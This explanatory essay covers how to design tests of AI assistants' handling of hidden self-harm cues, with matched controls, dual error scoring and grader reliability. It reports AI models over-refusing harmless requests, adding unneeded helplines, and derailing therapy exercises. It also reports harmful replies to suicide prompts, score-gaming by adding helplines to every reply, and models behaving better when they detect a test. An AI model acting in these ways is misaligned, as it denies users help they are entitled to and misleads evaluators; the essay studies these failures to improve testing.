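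Ash's users had come to the chatbot to talk about their mental health, so signs of distress were to be expected. General-purpose assistants get the same kind of hints among requests about recipes and spreadsheets. The study didn't examine real conversations with general-purpose assistants, but it did test three versions of GPT-5 on published questions. All three responded safely 100% of the time to the simplest set, which contained plainly unsafe requests. On ten harder prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%, compared with 0.4% for Ash. With only ten prompts, one that a model always gets wrong adds ten percentage points to its rate, so these figures are weak evidence that the newer versions were less safe. They do show that a model can score perfectly on an easy test and still give harmful replies to harder prompts.

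Ash was so cautious that it gave a direct answer only about 5% of the time to factual questions that clinicians considered very low risk, such as how common suicide is. The GPT-5 models always answered these questions.

In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that crisis alerts in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, appeared in some lower-risk cases but not in some higher-risk ones. This pattern suggests that the system was responding to something other than the level of danger, perhaps particular phrases. Changing the alert threshold wouldn't fix that, since a threshold set too high would make alerts too rare but still send them to the people in most danger.

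### What OpenAI's own scores measure

Companies test far more conversations than outside researchers can, but they also choose the test and the grader. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the previous version, according to its automated grader. Human experts who reviewed 677 replies found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Both results show progress, but they compare the new model with different older models, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

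OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the remaining 8% is not a failure rate for everyday chats. The company counts conversations about self-harm and suicide separately, so the 92% doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't measure how the model responds to a cue in an ordinary request.

Another OpenAI measure from the same month is even less informative about unstated signals. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* compares the model's August and October versions, mainly by a score called "not_unsafe". A reply passes if it contains nothing the company's policies forbid. This is a reasonable check that a model doesn't give dangerous instructions. But if someone sends a photo of fresh wounds and asks about a watch strap, the reply "the brown leather" would almost certainly pass, even though it ignores the wounds.

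## Building a test that counts both kinds of error

A test of how models handle unstated signals has to penalise them both for saying nothing when the evidence warrants a remark and for expressing concern when it doesn't. If every test case involves a user at risk, a model that asks every user about suicide gets full marks. Researchers have already worked out most of the parts of a better test.

### Writing the cases

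Clinicians should write the scenarios together with people who have been suicidal or have injured themselves. Clinicians know which details change the level of risk, and people who have been in crisis know what someone might type or show while trying to hide it.

Test writers also need local knowledge. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 10,003 messages, mostly from Singaporean sources, for testing how models respond to indirect distress. Ten experts who knew the local culture reviewed the categories and discussed youth slang such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. A test writer who didn't know this meaning could easily use the word in a case meant to be harmless. The set also has a category for everyday figures of speech, such as "Work is killing me today."

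Clinicians should label each scenario in advance with the response that the evidence available to the model justifies: an answer alone, a check-in or a direct question. The label should not depend on whether the imagined user is really at risk. The model misses a signal if it only answers when the label is a check-in or a direct question.

The labels should also separate past from present, because old scars and fresh wounds call for different replies. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes such time labels in 600 examples annotated by clinicians. Its seven types of crisis include domestic violence and child abuse, so the same approach could cover the example of the bruised face.

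### Matched controls

Every risky case then needs a matched control. If the risky photo shows fresh wounds on a forearm, one control can show the same forearm without them, and another can keep the wounds but have the user mention that their kitten caused them. The model should check in with the user in the risky case and only answer the question in both controls. The kitten control is more informative because a model that reacts to every mark on an arm will pass the first control but fail the second.

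MSSBench, from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), is an early example of this design. It has 1,960 request-image pairs. The image makes the request safe in half of them and unsafe in the other half.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, go further in a benchmark called JudiBench by crossing two images with two requests. For the watch strap, the images could be an arm with marks and an arm without. The requests could be "Which strap suits me?" and "I'm made up for a play, so which strap suits my character?" Write 1 where the model should raise a concern and 0 where it shouldn't:

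| | Ordinary request | Request that mentions the play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm with marks | 1 | 0 |
| Arm without marks | 0 | 0 |

He et al. subtract across each row, then subtract the second row's difference from the first's: (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A nonzero result means that changing the request matters more for one image than for the other. A model can't get all four cases right from the image alone or the request alone.

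If a risky case includes a photo, its control also has to include a picture. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that adding a blank image to text prompts made models refuse more harmless requests that sounded sensitive, but did not increase refusals of neutral ones. With a text-only control, a tester can't tell whether the model reacted to the wounds in the photo or to the presence of an image.

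### How MOSSBench measured oversensitivity

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models refuse harmless requests because of something in a picture. Its 300 cases fall into three equal groups. In the first, the picture contains something alarming but irrelevant, such as a dinosaur sculpture. In the second, the picture shows harm in order to oppose it, like a poster against domestic violence. In the third, the request has an unlikely harmful reading. For example, a user sends a photo of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether putting "it" in a cage is safe.

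Refusal rates ranged from 2% to 76%. The web version of Claude 3 Opus had the highest rate, but the model refused only 31% of the same requests through Anthropic's API. Although those models are long out of date, the gap is still a good reason to test the product people use, with its system prompt and filters, as well as the underlying model.

The researchers also made harmful versions of the requests, and found that models that refused more of these also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Five crowdworkers checked each case, and for 9% of the supposedly harmless requests, a majority thought an AI couldn't answer without providing harmful content.

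MOSSBench counts only refusals, which is its main limitation here. If a model recommends the leather strap and adds a suicide helpline, MOSSBench would record no error because the model complied with the request. Adding an unneeded helpline is probably the most common false alarm a cautious assistant would raise.

Later benchmarks measure more. *CSR-Bench* (2026) includes 296 harmless image-text pairs that contain a sensitive detail, and checks whether the model refuses and whether its answer is useful. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) describes a benchmark with one set of cases for missed dangers and another for oversensitivity.

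JudiBench comes closest to what is needed because it has four possible actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. "Review" means asking for clarification or checking a fact, mainly when a missing fact determines whether the model may help at all. In the watch strap example, the model can help immediately and check in with the user in the same reply, so a test of unstated signals needs a separate category for that.

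### Cue strength, later turns and repeated runs

The test should include several versions of each cue, such as injuries ranging from one faint scratch to clearly recent wounds. A good model will raise a concern more often as the evidence gets stronger. A model that raises a concern 60% of the time for every version isn't responding to the strength of the evidence, even if 60% is a reasonable average.

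A cue's visibility is separate from how strongly it suggests risk. An old scar may be obvious but weak evidence, while a sleeve may half hide a fresh wound. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure concealment. The method estimates the probability of each mental step that connects the picture and the text to a harmful meaning, multiplies these probabilities, and subtracts the product from 1. Two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.8. The score was designed for content such as disguised drug adverts and doesn't measure how likely a person is to be at risk, so clinicians would have to rate that separately.

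The conversation should continue for several turns, because a model can check in well and still give a bad second reply. In different versions, the user could blame the cat, get annoyed, ignore the question or admit that things have been hard. The controls should be just as long. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) does this with paired conversations about the same image that differ only in what the user intends. It also has text-only versions, which help show whether a model is using the picture.

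*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses another language model to play the user. The early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the researchers had to instruct them to behave more like people.

It is harder to simulate a user who hides their distress. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), clinicians read conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH and judged how openly each simulated user had disclosed their distress. Their judgment matched the level of disclosure in the user's instructions only 37% of the time. If a simulated user says they are suicidal, the case no longer tests an unstated signal. The safest remedy is to write the user's opening messages by hand and discard any run in which the user states the risk before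 the model raises it.

Each case also needs several runs, since a model may detect a cue in one run and miss it in the next. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested unprompted warnings about everyday dangers. The best model identified 71% of the risks in image sequences, but leading models missed 45% to 55% of risks in repeated trials. The paper attributes the misses more to unstable reasoning than to missing knowledge. A test still needs many different cases, because ten runs with one photo give a good estimate for that photo but very little information about others.

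### Getting the pictures

The easiest source of pictures would be social media, where some people post photos of their injuries. Those people didn't agree to appear in a test, and a tattoo or a bedroom wall may identify them. Tan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their forum posts, which are anonymised but otherwise keep their original wording, so someone could find the author by searching for a sentence.

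A better method is to photograph adult volunteers wearing theatrical make-up. The volunteers can consent to the exact use and withdraw later, and a photo of the same arm before the make-up is applied is an excellent control. For old scars, the test's makers could offer to pay adults who have them for a photo, without pressuring anyone to agree.

Generated images are cheaper and don't show a real person's body. Wu and colleagues made theirs with an image model and had people verify the final pairs. But if only the risky pictures are synthetic, a model may learn to detect the generator's artifacts instead of the wounds, so the controls should be generated the same way. The set needs a range of skin tones and lighting whichever method is used.

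The finished pictures shouldn't be freely downloadable, because they could distress people who self-injure and companies could train on the test. The people who label the pictures also need some protection. Tan and colleagues warned their practitioners in advance, let them skip cases or withdraw, and offered a debriefing.

### Scoring four things separately

A single pass or fail can't show a developer what to fix. For each reply, the test should record whether the model noticed the cue, whether it spoke, how it spoke, and whether it still helped:

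| | Fresh, unexplained wounds | No wounds, or a convincing explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | Can describe the wounds | Sees that there are none, or accepts the explanation |
| Spoke | Mentions them | Raises no concern |
| How it spoke | Tentatively, with no diagnosis | If it did raise a concern, the more intrusive the reply, the worse the score |
| Helped | Recommends a strap | Recommends a strap |

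Noticing is the hardest to measure, because a model that doesn't mention the wounds may have missed them or chosen not to bring them up. A tester can show it the same photo in a new chat and ask what is on the arm. This tests whether the model can see the wounds, but not whether it noticed them while choosing a strap. A developer who can read the model's reasoning may be able to tell.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) makes a similar separation for messages about suicidal thoughts, scoring whether a reply refuses, whether it names the risk, and whether it contains anything risky. The paper cautions that even good scores don't establish that a suicidal person would find the reply supportive or seek help because of it.

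### Why a point for every hotline is a mistake

Suppose a test gives a point to any reply that includes a helpline number. A model can earn every point by adding the number to every reply, including advice for the user with the kitten. If the company then trains the model to raise its score, the model will learn to do this.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in therapy exercises. In one exercise, patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. Models interrupted with crisis resources and calming techniques that defeat the purpose of the exercise. All four models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for giving a therapeutically appropriate reply. The researchers blame safety training, which is plausible, but comparing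 finished models can't separate its effect from that of everything else that went into them.

The test should give credit for including a helpline number only when the evidence justifies it, and deduct credit otherwise. Anthropic already divides its test requests into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous, and reports errors on the first two groups separately. But for benign requests, the errors it reports are refusals, so a model might not lose credit for adding an unneeded helpline number to a complete answer.

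### Comparing two models

Suppose that model A raises a concern in 90% of risky cases and 40% of controls, while model B does so in 70% and 5%. A test without controls would rank A first. Now give both models 10,000 photos, of which 100 are true cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 3,960 | 495 |
| Share of concerns that are justified | 2.2% | 12.4% |

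Model A finds 20 more true cases than Model B but raises 3,465 more false alarms, or about 173 for each extra case. B is therefore better unless a miss is more than about 173 times as bad as a false alarm. We assumed earlier that the ratio for a check-in is 50, so B is clearly better in that case.

The result depends on how common true cases are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 photos were true cases, A would miss 100 and raise 3,600 false alarms, while B would miss 300 and raise 450. The break-even ratio would fall to about 16, and A would win at a ratio of 50. A company could sensibly want B's behaviour in shopping chats and A's after an hour of hopeless messages. For these two models, the general formula is:

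break-even ratio = (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.70) × odds against risk

The odds against risk are 99 to 1 in the original example and 9 to 1 in the other.

These numbers are right only if the test measured both models exactly. With only 100 risky cases, B's 70% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, because 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) is about 0.09. The original break-even ratio of 173 would fall to about 120 if B's true rate is 61%, and rise to 315 if it is 79%. Halving the uncertainty would take 400 risky cases.

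The number of controls matters at least as much. If a test produces five false alarms in 100 controls, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Across the 9,900 harmless photos, that would mean roughly 200 to 1,100 false alarms. A test of rare signals should therefore have more controls than risky cases, but most existing tests of suicide risk have far fewer.

### When clinicians disagree

Experts don't always agree on what a good reply looks like. In Bentley's study, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. But when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

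Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much lower agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each applied a coherent philosophy, so an average of their scores would not represent any of their views. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

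Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Bentley's clinicians trained together, worked for the same company and answered 30 narrow items, whereas the psychiatrists gave broader ratings. Narrow items make agreement easier, partly because whoever wrote them has already decided what counts as a good response. For example, VERA-MH expects at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when a user's statements suggest possible risk. Raters who follow that rule may all fail a gentle "are you doing all right?", even if some of them would have asked the same thing themselves.

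Publishing each expert's verdict alongside the average is more honest than publishing the average alone. Tan and colleagues built six automated profiles, each imitating one practitioner, and scored the same replies against each profile. For one model, the share of replies that fully met the standard ranged from 65% to 91% among the three peer-support profiles. Each profile was based on only 30 cases, so some of that spread may come from poor imitation.

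### How far to trust an AI grader

Clinicians can't read every reply in a test with thousands of cases and repeated runs, so most tests use a language model to grade replies. *MHSafeEval* (2026) shows why simple agreement with human experts is a misleading way to check the grader. Its grader gave the same verdict as the experts on 78% to 87% of replies, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39.

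Two graders can agree often by chance when most replies fall into one category. Suppose a human and an AI grader each call 85% of replies harmful, but choose which ones at random. They will still agree about 75% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). If they actually agree 83% of the time, that is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same problem could easily occur with the controls, because most replies to them should express no concern.

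VERA-MH's graders did better, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 to 0.82 with the clinicians' consensus. They still missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings. Agreement was also lower when the simulated users disclosed less, although the groups were small. This matters because a test of unstated signals depends on users who disclose little. Each grader gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the job five times, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

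An AI grader is best suited to checking simple facts, such as whether the reply recommends a strap, mentions the arm or includes a phone number. Clinicians and people with lived experience should judge the tone and check a sample of the grader's results.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are in a test, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. They may be tipped off by a new account, a perfectly lit photo of a forearm or a simulated user whose writing is too polished. Testers can make the cases less obvious by mixing them with ordinary shopping requests and adding a realistic chat history. They can also run some cases with and without a note saying that this is a test. If the note changes the results a lot, the model's score may be a poor guide to its everyday behaviour.

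A model can also do well without recognising crisis signals if its developer has trained it on the test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so memorising them doesn't help, but Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still tune a model to the fixed set of simulated users. An independent tester should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

### VERA-MH and the other frameworks

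VERA-MH is the most fully developed public test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. It has 100 simulated users, and Belli and colleagues recommend holding two conversations of up to 30 turns with each. AI graders score whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. Testing one company's model costs about $220, cheap enough to repeat after every update.

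VERA-MH is much better at finding misses than false alarms. Only 10 of its 100 simulated users have no suicide risk, which gives 20 conversations. If a model raised no false alarms in those 20, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%. In the version Bentley studied, the rubric also classed a false alarm as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", however many the model raised. That rating is fair for one awkward question, but it doesn't capture the combined harm of asking millions of people unnecessarily. VERA-MH also uses only text, covers only suicide risk, and doesn't assess banners and alerts outside the chatbot's replies.

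Saltz and Leibowicz list VERA-MH with four other projects that have rather different purposes. MindBench.AI, supported by the National Alliance on Mental Illness, is an online platform for evaluating language models in mental health care. Transluce builds tools for studying models' behaviour and internal workings, and a new institute at Brown University will guide research on AI assistants for mental health. A framework for auditing AI companies calls for deep access and continuous monitoring. Such an audit could check that a company ran a test honestly, but someone would still have to write the test.

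Participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop wanted a shared benchmark because AI labs currently grade their own systems against their own rubrics. A public rubric doesn't fully solve that problem. Spring Health, which helped develop VERA-MH, gave its own AI 82 out of 100. The company had used earlier results to decide what to improve. That is a good use of a test, but it makes the final score weaker evidence of how the product would do on unfamiliar cases. A single number also can't show how many of the lost points came from misses and how many from false alarms.

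### What only real conversations could show

Invented cases can't show how often real users send ambiguous photos, how many of those photos have innocent explanations, or what people do after a check-in. *Beyond Simulations*, the study of the mental health chatbot Ash, shows how much work it takes to find out even part of this. Clinicians read 600 random conversations, without knowing which ones a model had flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and found either in 6. The model had flagged all 6, along with 5 others.

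If a test detects six out of six real cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 54%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval. To find 100 real cases for a more precise estimate, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations if 1% of them qualified. If only 0.15% of a general assistant's conversations qualified, they would have to read about 67,000.

Even then, researchers can't tell from a transcript that someone was at risk if the person gave no sign of it. They would have to ask users afterwards, with their consent, how they had been and whether the check-in had helped, annoyed them or made them more careful about what they shared. The strongest design would be a randomised trial in which some users who gave an ambiguous cue got a check-in and others got only a careful answer. Such a trial would be defensible where the evidence of risk was weak or moderate,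 since experts disagree about what to do in those cases, but not where someone seemed to be in immediate danger. It could measure whether people sought help, but it would need to be enormous to detect an effect on deaths.

Misses occur in conversations that nobody flagged, so finding them seriously invades users' privacy. Reviewers have to read these private chats and look at photos of people's bodies. Asking for consent makes this much more acceptable, but the people most afraid of discovery are probably the least likely to agree, so the sample would underrepresent the users the test is for.

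Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations and let researchers use them, so that no single lab controlled the data. The collection would still be an attractive target for hackers and lawyers, so it should hold as little as possible. The third party could delete each photo once clinicians had labelled it and publish only the counts.
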